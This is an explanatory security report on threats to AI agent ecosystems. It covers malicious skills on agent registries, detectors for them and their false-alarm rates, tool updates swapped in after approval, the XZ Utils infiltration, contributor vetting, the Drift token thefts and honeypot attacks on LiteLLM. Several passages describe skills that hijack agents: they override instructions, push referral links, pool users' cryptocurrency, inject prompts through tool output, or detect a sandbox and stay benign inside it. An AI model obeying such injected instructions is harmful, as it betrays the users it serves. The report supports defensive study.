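ClawHub responded by sending every new skill to VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, a language model reads the whole skill, including its scripts, and summarises what it does. The market approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that harmful instructions in plain language could still get through. ClawHub added its own scanner, ClawScan, and in June announced that NVIDIA would help with screening.

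Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that the market had not blocked, including the two TradingView assistants. Another contained an ordinary malware installer followed by 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to process.

The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One gave financial advice, but first fetched a list of products from the publisher's website and told the agent to always use the referral links on it. The publisher could change the recommendations without editing the skill, so a daily scan of the skill's files would have missed the changes. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could profit from launching a new token. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

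### The study of 98,380 skills

Koi's audit covered only ClawHub. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected a much larger set of 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mostly list skills hosted on GitHub.

The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads and runs a program. A language model also checked the skills' instructions for attempts to override the user or hide something. This left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in a sandbox with fake keys and passwords, usually three to five times with different requests, and recorded its files, commands and network traffic. In these runs, 762 candidates did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside address.

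Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills, comparing what each one did with its description. They labelled a skill malicious only if both thought this at least probable, which left 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools for security testing, managing passwords or similar work.

The true number is probably higher. The researchers checked 413 candidates that had failed the sandbox stage and judged that 1.9 percent were attacks they had missed. At that rate, all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would include about 78 more malicious skills. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that hadn't activated within the 60-second test. The study doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm.

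Liu and colleagues treat the registries' removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. This is fairly weak evidence, because a registry loses little by deleting a skill that researchers have reported. When the *MalSkills* researchers tried to repeat the work, they could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and Liu and colleagues' published scanner flagged only six of those. It may have flagged so few because the attackers' servers had gone offline, so the skills no longer did anything visible in a sandbox.

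The study sorts the attackers into two main types by method. "Data thieves", who run downloaded code and usually steal credentials, account for 110 of the 157 skills. "Agent hijackers", who override the agent's instructions, account for 16. Eight skills did both, far fewer than one would expect if the methods were unrelated. But a single publisher made 85 of the skills, each imitating a different brand and all sharing 26 identical lines, so counting these near-copies separately exaggerates the evidence for two distinct types of attacker. Even so, a scanner that reads only code will miss most hijackers. The researchers labelled 632 harmful features, 84 percent of them in the skills' instruction files.

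### How four detectors work

*MalSkills* first lists every sensitive operation in a skill, such as reading a file or contacting a server. It uses 2,665 fixed rules to find operations in code and a language model to find those described in words. It then links the operations into a graph showing where data could travel, for example from a file of cloud keys to an outside address. Finally, it uses fixed patterns and a language model to check whether the graph looks malicious. The model matters most at this last step, where removing it raised false alarms on 100 harmless skills from 5 to 49.

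Zhao and colleagues' detector relies less on a language model's judgment. It uses the model to translate each of a skill's instructions into simple program statements, such as "read this file" or "send this data", and joins these to the skill's real code. It then tracks whether each piece of data comes from a trusted source, whether it is sensitive and what it could be used to do. The decision rests mostly on fixed rules. The translation was fully correct for 92.5 to 94.5 percent of 400 test instructions, depending on the model. The detector consistently caught the PowerPoint skill, which several other detectors missed.

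The attention-based detector closely checks only part of each skill. A language model uses attention to weigh how much each part of a text matters to what it is doing. Etteib and colleagues reason that a harmful instruction can work only if it attracts the agent's attention. They run each skill through a small model, keep the five passages that draw the most attention, and ask a larger model whether any of them is malicious. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34 in fees for the larger model, compared with about $76 to have it read every skill in full.

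In the laboratory test, finding the harmful passage was easier than judging it. The passage was among the top five for 86 percent of malicious skills, but the larger model recognised only 52 percent of the skills as malicious.

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also shows the judging model only part of the file. It searches the file for 530 text patterns and approves it immediately if there are no matches. Otherwise, it sends the model up to 20 short extracts around the matches. This reduced the text sent to the model by 77 percent, and a check took about 0.8 seconds on average, fast enough to run whenever somebody installs a skill.

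The table gives each detector's results on its developers' own test. The false-alarm rate for program analysis is a calculation from the published averages.

| Detector | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalSkills* | 100 malicious, 100 harmless | 92% | 5% |
| Program analysis (Zhao and colleagues) | 117 malicious, 117 harmless | 95% | About 24% |
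| Attention, five passages (Etteib and colleagues) | 21 malicious, 120 harmless | 52% | 0% |
| SkillGate (Yang and colleagues) | 150 malicious, 1,500 harmless | 77% | 1.1% |

These figures can't be used to rank the detectors because the tests differ too much. For instance, SkillGate's malicious files were written by hand for the test, while those in the first two rows came from real registries.

Zhao and colleagues also ran MalSkills on their own test set, where it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the harmless skills, compared with 14 percent in its developers' test. Both tests used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the choice of model can't explain the gap. The harmless skills in the new test may have been harder to judge, or the two teams may have set up the detector differently.

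### Why most alarms can be false

At least 9 percent of the skills in each test set are malicious. Koi's first audit of ClawHub found a similar share, about 12 percent, but four scans of more than 60,000 skills each confirmed less than 1 percent. If a registry has N skills, m of them malicious, and a scanner catches a fraction r of the malicious ones and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of its alarms that are right is:

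rm / (rm + f(N − m))

If exactly 157 of the 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' study are malicious, a scanner that catches 95 percent of them raises about 149 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 98,223, it raises about 1,964 false alarms. Only about 7 percent of its alarms are then correct, even though its error rates seem low.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms, but it also misses some malicious skills. Yang and colleagues found that SkillGate's text patterns alone caught 90 percent of malicious files and flagged 27.1 percent of harmless ones. Adding the language model as a second check reduced these figures to 76.9 and 1.13 percent, which means the model kept about 85 percent of the true alarms and dismissed about 96 percent of the false ones. The table applies these rates to the same 98,380 skills.

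| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner with 95% caught and 2% wrongly flagged | 149 | 1,964 | 7% |
| The same scanner, then a second check as good as SkillGate's | 127 | 82 | 61% |
| SkillGate's text patterns alone | 141 | 26,618 | 0.5% |
| SkillGate's patterns and language model | 121 | 1,110 | 10% |

The second row is optimistic because SkillGate's text patterns flag so many harmless skills that its model had many easy mistakes to correct. Harmless skills that a better first scanner wrongly flags are likely to be harder for the second check to clear, especially if both checks look for the same things. After a text scanner, a sandbox is a more useful second check than another text scanner.

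Small tests may also poorly predict a detector's false-alarm rate on a whole registry. At its test rate of 5 percent, *MalSkills* would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the 150,108 skills its developers scanned, but it flagged only 620 skills, of which they confirmed 400 as malicious. Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills on ClawHub, also far fewer than its test suggested, and 627 turned out to be malicious. Both test sets included popular harmless skills, which may install software and run commands more often than the average skill.

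The results still depend on how reviewers treat doubtful cases. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and found 131 malicious ones, 80 tools for security testing and 27 clear false alarms. They couldn't agree on the other 121. Their reported precision of 83 percent leaves out the testing tools and the disputed skills. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would fall to 47 percent.

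### When an approved tool changes

A review of a skill or tool server covers only the version examined. In September 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious update to postmark-mcp, an unofficial npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions worked as described, and a careful review of them would have found nothing wrong. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The email skill in Liu and colleagues' study did the same thing through written instructions, but the postmark-mcp instruction was in the server's code, so the agent never saw it.

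Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, tested this kind of attack on seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They wrote a harmless tool for tidying text, had each framework approve it, and then replaced it with a version that had the same name and description but also leaked a file of fake credentials, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a file, depending on the test. All seven frameworks let the new code use the permissions granted to the old code.

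The extra action succeeded in all 2,100 trials, and the tool still returned the correct text in 99.6 percent of them. When the researchers instead added an instruction to the tool's description telling the model to take the extra action, only about 20 percent of attempts succeeded. Some frameworks required confirmation before each use of the tool, which the test program gave automatically. A person might have refused, but the confirmation request was about using the tool and wouldn't have shown that its code had changed.

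Code review worked when it was used. The researchers added a code scanner to the first approval step, and it blocked the harmful version every time they submitted it at the start. They then also tested several ways of checking updates.

| Check on each update | Harmful updates | Legitimate updates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the approved version | Stopped | Also stopped, until somebody approves them |
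| Reject files that have changed too much | Strict enough to stop all three test attacks | 22 of 40 rejected |
| Have a language model review the code | 98% rejected if readable, 7% if disguised | All 100 readable ones passed; 9 of 100 disguised ones did not |
| Run the update in a sandbox | Alarms in all 30 standard tests | No alarms in 30 tests |

Measuring how much a file has changed is a poor test of safety, because a one-line addition like the one in postmark-mcp would probably pass any limit loose enough to allow normal maintenance. The sandbox did best, even with disguised code, but another harmful version detected the sandbox and behaved normally until it ran elsewhere. Longer sandbox tests took nearly two minutes each, which would be slow for an agent with dozens of tools that update often.

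Kan and colleagues recommend approving only the exact code that somebody examined, so that any change to the code or its dependencies cancels the approval. They would also limit what each tool can do while it runs. The shop can do both for its order-database server by recording the approved version's hash and blocking every network connection except the one to the database. A malicious update that got through review would then have trouble sending the orders anywhere. The shop can't take a hash of the parcel tracker, whose code it never sees, so its main protection is to send the delivery company only parcel numbers.

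## Checking the people behind open-source components

The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp contained nothing malicious, so an analyst could only have got early warning of the malicious update by looking at the package's publisher. Some security firms now investigate the people who write and approve open-source components to catch fake contributors before they do harm. Some of these firms also look for genuine contributors with ties to a hostile government.

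Most of the evidence is public. Git, the system that most open-source projects use to track changes, stores each change as a commit, with its author's name, email address, local time and time zone. GitHub shows when somebody opened an account and who approved each proposed change. An investigator can work out how long a contributor has been active, how quickly they gained the right to approve changes, and who vouched for them. A company email address may reveal an employer, and CVs and university pages can identify others. The investigator can then check these employers against sanctions lists.

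### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools used in most versions of Linux. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless change, and then sent more.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how Tan took over. In April 2022, an account called Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was neglecting Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. In June, Kumar wrote that the project would make no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take a bigger role. Another account, Dennis Ens, then mentioned those problems while suggesting that Collin hand the project to someone else. By the end of December, Tan could add changes without asking Collin. The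 journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses used in the pressure campaign had never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data, so they were probably fake.

Tan then did the ordinary work of a maintainer for more than a year. In February 2024, Tan hid malicious code in test files and published a release with an altered build script that activated it. The code would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the code in March while investigating why remote logins were using so much processor time. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux distributions.

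Reading the code more carefully might not have helped. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found that only eight of Tan's commits contained malicious code, and that the rest looked much like an enthusiastic volunteer's work. Collin (posting as Larhzu, 2024) points out that the test files were harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the public repository. Comparing the release with its source would have revealed the extra script, but genuine releases often add such scripts too.

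In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) tested whether contribution records could have exposed Tan. She collected records from XZ Utils and 19 similar projects. She searched them for fairly new contributors who had approved their own changes without review, and separately for people who had written more than 5 percent of a project's commits while active for less than 20 percent of its history.

Each search produced four names after filtering, and Tan was on both lists. The other five people turned out to be genuine. Nealon cleared most of them through a company or project email address, and one had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person.

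This is promising because Tan's first self-approved change came about 14 months before the malicious code. But Nealon knew whom she was looking for and adjusted the searches after seeing the first results. The data included only one real attacker, so we can't tell how many others the method would miss. An attacker could also have a second false account approve each change. Nealon advises investigators not to presume malice, which is sensible because five of the six people flagged were innocent.

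### What the time zones showed

After the discovery, many people tried to work out where Tan lived. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted Tan's commits by time zone and found 676 at eight hours ahead of UTC (the international reference time), ten at three hours ahead and four at two hours ahead. The eight-hour zone covers China, Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, among other places. The other two fit Israel and much of eastern Europe, where clocks are two hours ahead in winter and three in summer.

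Colomar, a Linux developer, suspected that the 14 commits with odd time zones came from visits to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied the same day that Collin had processed many of them, so they might carry Collin's time zone instead of Tan's. Collin worked from Finland, which uses the two zones found in those commits. Two days later Colomar checked the recent commits again, agreed that they were "a red herring", and concluded that Tan had consistently used the Chinese time zone. Bachmeyer, another participant, remarked that the mistake had already had quite a bit of press. It also appears in the documentation for Defected, a tool that searches commit records for suspicious contributors, where Tan's "rapidly-changing timezones" are the main example.

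The consistent time zone isn't good evidence of location either, because anybody can change the time zone on a computer. Bachmeyer (2024) therefore ignored the zones and looked at the times of the commits, which are harder to fake over two years. About 85 percent of the commits fell between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC.

| If Tan was in | Local time of most commits | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8 pm to 1 am | A volunteer working in the evening, or somebody imitating one |
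| Moscow | 3 pm to 8 pm | A late shift |
| Eastern South America | 9 am to 2 pm | The first part of an office day |

Bachmeyer thought the sharp start and finish looked like office hours, but called the pattern a weak indicator. A start at noon UTC would also fit an office on the US east coast in summer. However, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) found no sign of the shift that American clock changes would have caused, and noted that anyone can alter commit times before uploading them. A volunteer in China, as Tan claimed to be, would also be expected to work in the evening, so the pattern can't distinguish a real volunteer from a well-run imitation.

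Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. The patience and the supporting accounts suggest a well-funded organisation. Many people assume it was a government, and they may well be right, but the commit records aren't enough to identify which government or to rule out a private group.

### Workers hired under false names

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at companies under borrowed or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. A worker hired by a company that publishes AI components may also gain permission to change those components.

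In July 2024, KnowBe4, a US security-training company, reported that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews. The applicant had passed the background check by using a real American's identity. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and staff cut the laptop off about 25 minutes later. The company then shared its evidence with Mandiant and the FBI, and concluded that the employee was North Korean.

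An employer usually posts the worker's laptop to a US address, where a paid helper keeps it running so that the worker can control it from abroad. In July 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for running one of these "laptop farms". The workers she helped got jobs at 309 US companies. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home, which she had labelled with the company and identity for each. These labelled laptops are much better evidence than anything in a commit record, but only the police could have collected them.

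Employers have to rely on smaller signs. Amazon reportedly caught one worker in 2025 because keystrokes from a laptop in Arizona took more than 110 milliseconds to arrive, longer than they should have from inside the country. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that they were increasingly applying for AI jobs.

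A delay suggests that somebody is controlling the laptop from far away, but not that they are in North Korea. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison et al., 2026) summarises a meeting of 12 participants from six US government agencies. One difficulty discussed there was telling a state's agent from an employee working at the beach. An employer also needs to look for links between applicants, such as reused CVs, phone numbers or delivery addresses.

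North Korean groups also attack developers from outside, in ways that an employer's background checks would not stop. SiliconANGLE's *Lazarus turns open source into a weapon in its latest global espionage* (2025) reports that the security firm Sonatype linked 234 malicious packages to the Lazarus group in about seven months. Elastic Security Labs describes a group aligned with North Korea that reversed the false-worker scheme by posing as a recruiter and giving developers a malicious coding test.

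### Strider and Hunted Labs

Two US companies, Strider and Hunted Labs, look at contributors who use their real names. Both published findings in 2025 about people and companies with Russian or Chinese links.

| Project | How the firm found the link | Link | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| openvino-genai, for running AI models on ordinary computers | Strider checked contributors' employers and universities | Two maintainers had worked for Russian companies now under US sanctions | None reported |
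| treelib, for organising data | The same | The owner works for Alibaba Cloud in China | None reported |
| easyjson, for exchanging data between programs | Hunted Labs' software flagged apparent control from Moscow | Developers at the Russian internet company VK run it | None found |
| fast-glob, for finding files | A public profile and website identified the maintainer | The only maintainer works for Yandex, a Russian technology company | None found |

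Strider's *Lying in wait* (2025) scores contributors' risk from one to four based on their connections to organisations that Strider considers risky. More than 21 percent of openvino-genai's contributors had a score above zero. The two maintainers scored four. One had worked for MFI Soft, part of a group that supplies Russia's state surveillance system, and the other had worked for the security company Positive Technologies. Both could approve other people's changes, and one also worked on the system that builds releases, so they could do serious damage if they wanted to.

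Their employment history is less useful for judging whether they would. Strider doesn't give dates for these jobs, so readers can't tell whether the companies were already under sanctions when the maintainers worked there. Strider also counts it against both maintainers that they studied at the state university in Nizhny Novgorod, which does military research. Intel, which develops OpenVINO, had a large engineering centre in that city for years, so many of the project's developers probably studied there.

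The treelib case is weaker. Strider reports that the owner's university has ties to the Chinese military, that he took part in research on surveillance methods, and that Alibaba Cloud reports software flaws to a database shared with Chinese intelligence. It reports nothing wrong with treelib, but it titled the case "One individual's Contribution to the PRC's Cyber Strategy".

Some news reports claimed more than Strider did. Nickel (2025), in *Git Grift*, described the 21 percent as people who were affiliated with hostile states or had work relationships with them, although a score above zero could mean a minor connection. Route Fifty (2025), in *Foreign adversaries are trying to weaponize open-source software, report finds*, wrote that state-linked hackers were covertly working to insert backdoors. Strider lists earlier attacks by such hackers, but neither of its case studies describes one.

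Hunted Labs found easyjson while helping a customer look for foreign control in its software. According to Red Cell Partners' *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code*, Russian contributors made more than 85 percent of the project's commits. Cybersecurity Help's *Widely used Easyjson tool tied to Russia's VK poses national security risk* adds that VK's chief executive is under sanctions, but most of the work on easyjson predates 2020.

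Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) reports that fast-glob is downloaded about 70 million times a week and used in at least 30 US Defense Department software packages. The maintainer told Nextgov/FCW that he started the project before joining Yandex, that it was never part of his job, and that nobody had ever asked him to manipulate it. Hunted Labs had not contacted him before publishing, according to Slashdot's *Defense Department Reportedly Relies On Utility Written by Russian Dev*.

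### The dispute over foreign links

Hunted Labs argues in its report on fast-glob that somebody living in Russia is more likely to meet state security officers and could be susceptible to coercion. This concern applies even if the maintainer is honest. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, told Nextgov/FCW that the maintainer "might be totally fine" but is subject to a legal system he can't control. Barnes has a commercial interest, since he is now a president at Red Cell Partners, which backs Hunted Labs. Reviewing today's code wouldn't settle the concern about coercion, because the risk lies in a future update.

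Anchore (2025), a company that sells tools for listing and checking software components, sees no cause for alarm about either project. It points out that the Russian links are public knowledge because nobody hid them. A spy could claim to live somewhere else, so screening by declared location mostly finds honest people. Anchore also asks who would decide which countries deserve scrutiny.

Checks on contributors can harm honest people. In October 2024, the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. In a privacy forum thread called *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can't Live Without*, one member noted that one of these developers had contributed 518 changes to the kernel. Others objected to treating nationality as evidence, though one usefully distinguished state-linked companies from the general population.

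The two sides are partly arguing about different dangers. Anchore is right that an openly Russian profile is poor evidence of an infiltrator, but a maintainer who is exactly who they claim to be could still be coerced. But nobody has given a good estimate of how likely coercion is. Strider's introduction describes five earlier incidents, and none is known to have involved an honest maintainer forced to add malicious code.

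Control by a company seems a better reason for concern than where a developer lives or studied. VK's managers could order employees to change easyjson as part of their jobs, while Yandex has no such role in fast-glob. But developers can also do harm without a hostile government's involvement. Krebs on Security (2022) describes developers who added protests against the war in Ukraine to their packages, aimed at Russian users. Most only displayed messages, but node-ipc, whose maintainer was American, overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus.

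Fast-glob's later history also gives some support to those who prefer to focus on the code. As of October 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded about 690 million downloads a month and no new release for almost two years, so no harmful update had followed Hunted Labs' warning. In August, however, somebody published a malicious lookalike called fast-glob-fast. OSV's *MAL-2026-14177* (2026) describes an installation script that altered the file controlling who can log in to a computer remotely. An ordinary package scan could find that script without any information about the publisher.

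### What official guidance recommends

US guidance is most specific about employees. In January 2025, the FBI advised companies to verify remote workers' identities throughout their employment, compare applicants' CVs and contact details, and do as much hiring as possible in person. It also recommended limiting which employees can install remote-control software.

There is less guidance on volunteers. A July 2025 memo from the US defence secretary told the Defense Department not to buy software "susceptible to adversarial foreign influence" that endangers its missions. Nextgov/FCW's account of the memo doesn't include a test for whether a free package with a foreign maintainer meets that description. Hamer and colleagues report that some organisations check the identity of every maintainer they rely on, while other participants in their study preferred to judge a project by its reputation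 and visible work. One participant said that hardly anybody reviews open-source code, so organisations have to examine either the people or the changes.

Other rules focus on the software. A 2021 US executive order requires federal suppliers to provide a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. With such a list, a company could quickly find every copy of easyjson, whether it was worried about VK or an ordinary flaw. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes the companies that sell a product, rather than unpaid maintainers, responsible for checking its components.

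Both sides of the dispute should be able to accept a rule that nobody can publish a change alone. Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a meeting of industry representatives, said they treat every commit as potentially malicious, whoever wrote it. An independent reviewer could catch a harmful change from a fake contributor or from a real one under pressure, and would also help if somebody hijacked a maintainer's account. Hayden Smith, co-founder of Hunted Labs, says that, geopolitics aside, a project as popular as fast-glob shouldn't have only one maintainer. Somebody has to pay for the extra people, though, and XZ Utils shows the risk of accepting any volunteer who offers to help.

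Meeting in person helps with that part of the problem. Debian requires developers to meet before they vouch for each other's digital keys, which would have been an obstacle for Jia Tan. The rule applies to every nationality, although it is harder on people who can't travel or who have good reasons to use a pseudonym. It doesn't protect against coercion, because a coerced maintainer can still show a genuine passport.

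Users can take some precautions without investigating anybody. After Freund reported the malicious code in XZ Utils, Arch Linux began building the tools from the public repository, which did not contain the altered script. A company worried about fast-glob could review the current version once, keep its own copy and examine any later release before using it. The shop's developer could do the same for a few components with access to customers' data or the gateway's keys. That would be more practical than checking the backgrounds of everyone behind hundreds of packages.

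## Watching the running application for intruders

Checks on packages, skills and contributors can't reveal an intruder who gets in with a stolen token and uses only clean components. They can also miss code that stays inactive until it runs outside the sandbox. Detecting either requires recording what the running application does and setting alerts for events worth investigating.

### What to record

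| Record | Intrusion it can reveal | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including text returned by tools | Prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a parcel's status | A customer pasting in odd text |
| Tool calls | A hijacked agent or an altered tool, such as a refund nobody requested | A new feature |
| Model requests, with the key, address and model used | Somebody else using a stolen key | A developer trying another model |
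| Amount of model use | Resale of stolen access | A busy sales day |
| Outgoing connections, with the program that made each | Malicious code sending data or contacting a control server | A software update |
| Changes to keys, permissions, tools and model versions | An intruder gaining access or preparing a way back in | Maintenance |

OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording who or what made each tool call, what the call acted on, whether a person approved it, and an identifier that links it to the other steps in the task. If the assistant searches documents, the log should identify every passage that went into the prompt. An investigator can then trace a hidden instruction to its document and to the account that added it. OWASP also suggests keeping the agent's stated reasoning, but warns that this is model output too and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The agent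 must not be able to change any of these records, or an intruder who controls it could erase the evidence.

Most recorded events are harmless, so the analyst must choose which should raise an alarm. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommended prioritizing four events: a program that handles outside data starts a command shell or a downloader, something collects passwords or keys, somebody uses those keys, and a new program contacts an unusual address. Elastic would keep these alarms on even for approved agents. That seems right, because an intruder who hijacks one would also benefit from any exemption.

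Smith-DaSilva's *Part Two* describes alarms sold by the security company Panther. One goes off when someone removes the restriction on which addresses can use an OpenAI account, and another when someone creates a key with administrator rights. These changes are rare enough for a person to check each one. A third alarm flags any request to Amazon's model service above a fixed size, between 3,000 and 5,000 tokens depending on the model. This one is less convincing, because an agent's request often includes long instructions, tool descriptions and the earlier conversation, so ordinary work could set it off all day. It would be better to compare each hour's use with the shop's past use.

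### From an alarm to the component

Suppose an alarm reports that the shop's order-database tool server has started a command shell and contacted an unfamiliar address. The analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Confirm the event and its time in a separate record, such as the hosting company's network log.
2. Find out which program started the shell, then which program started that one, until the trail reaches a known component.
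3. Look for a tool call just before the event. If there was one, read what the model had in its prompt. If there wasn't, the component's own code may have acted by itself, or somebody may have reached it from outside.
4. Compare the component and its dependencies with the approved versions, and list any recent changes.
5. List every key and service that the component could reach, and check for their use from strange addresses.
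6. Search the shop's other systems for the same indicators.

The shop shouldn't wait for the last step before acting, because a hijacked agent can keep working while people investigate. OWASP recommends revoking keys and isolating the affected systems in a way that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. But the developer shouldn't rebuild the server immediately, since that would destroy much of the evidence.

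It is usually better to cut the server's network connections but leave it running while somebody copies its memory and list of active programs, because restarting it would erase both. The developer should then copy the disk, the gateway's database, the agent's conversations and stored memory, and the exact packages, skills and tool descriptions in use. A registry may withdraw a malicious release within hours, so the saved copy could be the only one the analyst can get. The developer also needs to note each revoked key's identifier, so they can search for it in other companies' logs, and ask those companies to keep the relevant records. OWASP adds that investigators should document who has handled the evidence and separate established facts from inferences.

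### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, somebody used tokens from Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, to take data from hundreds of companies. Drift belongs to the sales-software firm Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support requests, and Drift held the tokens for those connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the case (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The intruder exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", which could also be true because it has so many customers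 overall.

Google first thought the thefts affected only Salesforce data. Two days after its report, it confirmed that the intruder had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens covered hundreds of other services, including Slack and OpenAI. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

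Cloudflare (2025), an internet-services company, published a detailed timeline of its own case.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 9 | The intruder tries a Cloudflare customer's token, which doesn't work |
| August 12 | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account and lists the kinds of data in it |
| August 13 and 14 | The intruder studies the support cases, counts users and checks the limits on requests |
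| August 16 | The intruder counts the support cases |
| August 17 | The intruder copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job 24 seconds later |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| August 23 | The two companies notify Cloudflare |

Cloudflare learned of the theft when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about "unusual Drift-related activity", though Cloudflare doesn't explain in its account what they had noticed first. The intruder used a valid token to make requests that the token allowed, so there was no cracked password or malicious file to find.

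The requests were still strange for a chatbot. Drift had little reason to count every user, export all the support cases at once or delete the export job. The software making the requests identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which suggests a tool for collecting data from many companies. Senders can easily change this name, so searching for it helps find past intrusions but does little to prevent new ones. Several of the addresses Google listed were also suspicious because they belonged to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Most of the activity at Cloudflare came from an Amazon address, which may have looked less suspicious because Drift also ran on Amazon's cloud.

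The intruder deleted the export job, but Larsen and colleagues found that Salesforce's logs were intact, and Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining records. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens, and replaced them. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

Okta, a company that manages logins, fared better because it had already limited connections to its Salesforce account to approved addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* describes failed attempts to use a stolen Drift token against that account. The token alone wasn't enough to get in. The same restriction would have been useful again within months. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that in late October 2025 attackers began using tokens stolen through Gainsight, another application connected to Salesforce. The shop could restrict the delivery company's token in the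 same way if its web store has the option.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, traced the thefts to a Salesloft GitHub account. The Record reports that the intruder had access to the account from March to June, then reached Drift's Amazon systems and took the tokens. When Salesloft released these findings, it had not yet explained how the intruder got into the account or reached the tokens from there, according to CyberScoop.

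Google calls the actor UNC6395. "UNC" stands for "uncategorized", meaning Google had grouped the thefts into an activity cluster but hadn't linked it to a known group. Google had seen the actor's searches for credentials, so it assessed that the actor mainly wanted those. In late August, Google had not determined the actor's origin or larger motive.

Members of a new Telegram channel, whose name combined those of three known hacking groups, claimed responsibility for the thefts. Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs on Security that they seemed to know only what had been in the news, and that no compelling evidence linked the thefts to ShinyHunters, one of the three groups. Someone involved could have proved it by revealing an unpublished detail.

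The Hacker News (2025) reports that the FBI treated UNC6395 and UNC6040 as two groups that got into Salesforce accounts in different ways. UNC6040, whose members called themselves ShinyHunters, phoned employees and persuaded them to connect a malicious application. The two groups' shared interest in Salesforce isn't good evidence of a connection, since many criminals would want the data there. AppOmni, a security vendor, described UNC6395 as a suspected Chinese state actor, but Google's report names no country or government.

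### Attacks on gateways and tool servers

Security firms also run honeypots, which are decoy systems that look like poorly protected services, and record what visitors do. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes what the firm saw on honeypots running LiteLLM and other AI software in 2026.

Some attackers exploited a flaw that made LiteLLM accept any token, even a single letter. Others used LiteLLM's page for testing tool servers to run a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The test reported a successful connection, and the attackers' script deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory. Searching the disk would have revealed little, but a record of which programs started which others would have shown LiteLLM launching a downloader. Wiz recommends monitoring process launches this way because it works regardless of how the attacker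 got in.

Attackers also seem to have used prompt injection to make agents run commands. The commands looked up internet addresses, each containing a code for its target, so the attackers could tell which attempts had worked without seeing the agents' answers. Wiz had records of the commands but not of the prompts, so it worked out a likely prompt from published attacks. The shop has good reason to record both, because the commands alone can't confirm how the attack began.

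Several attackers clearly knew the software. Because LiteLLM's master key wasn't in a file, they read it from the running program's memory. One hid a miner in a folder named after Anthropic's Claude Code, where an administrator might expect to see AI software. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) advises following a break-in like this with a review of every key, tool server and other service the gateway could reach.

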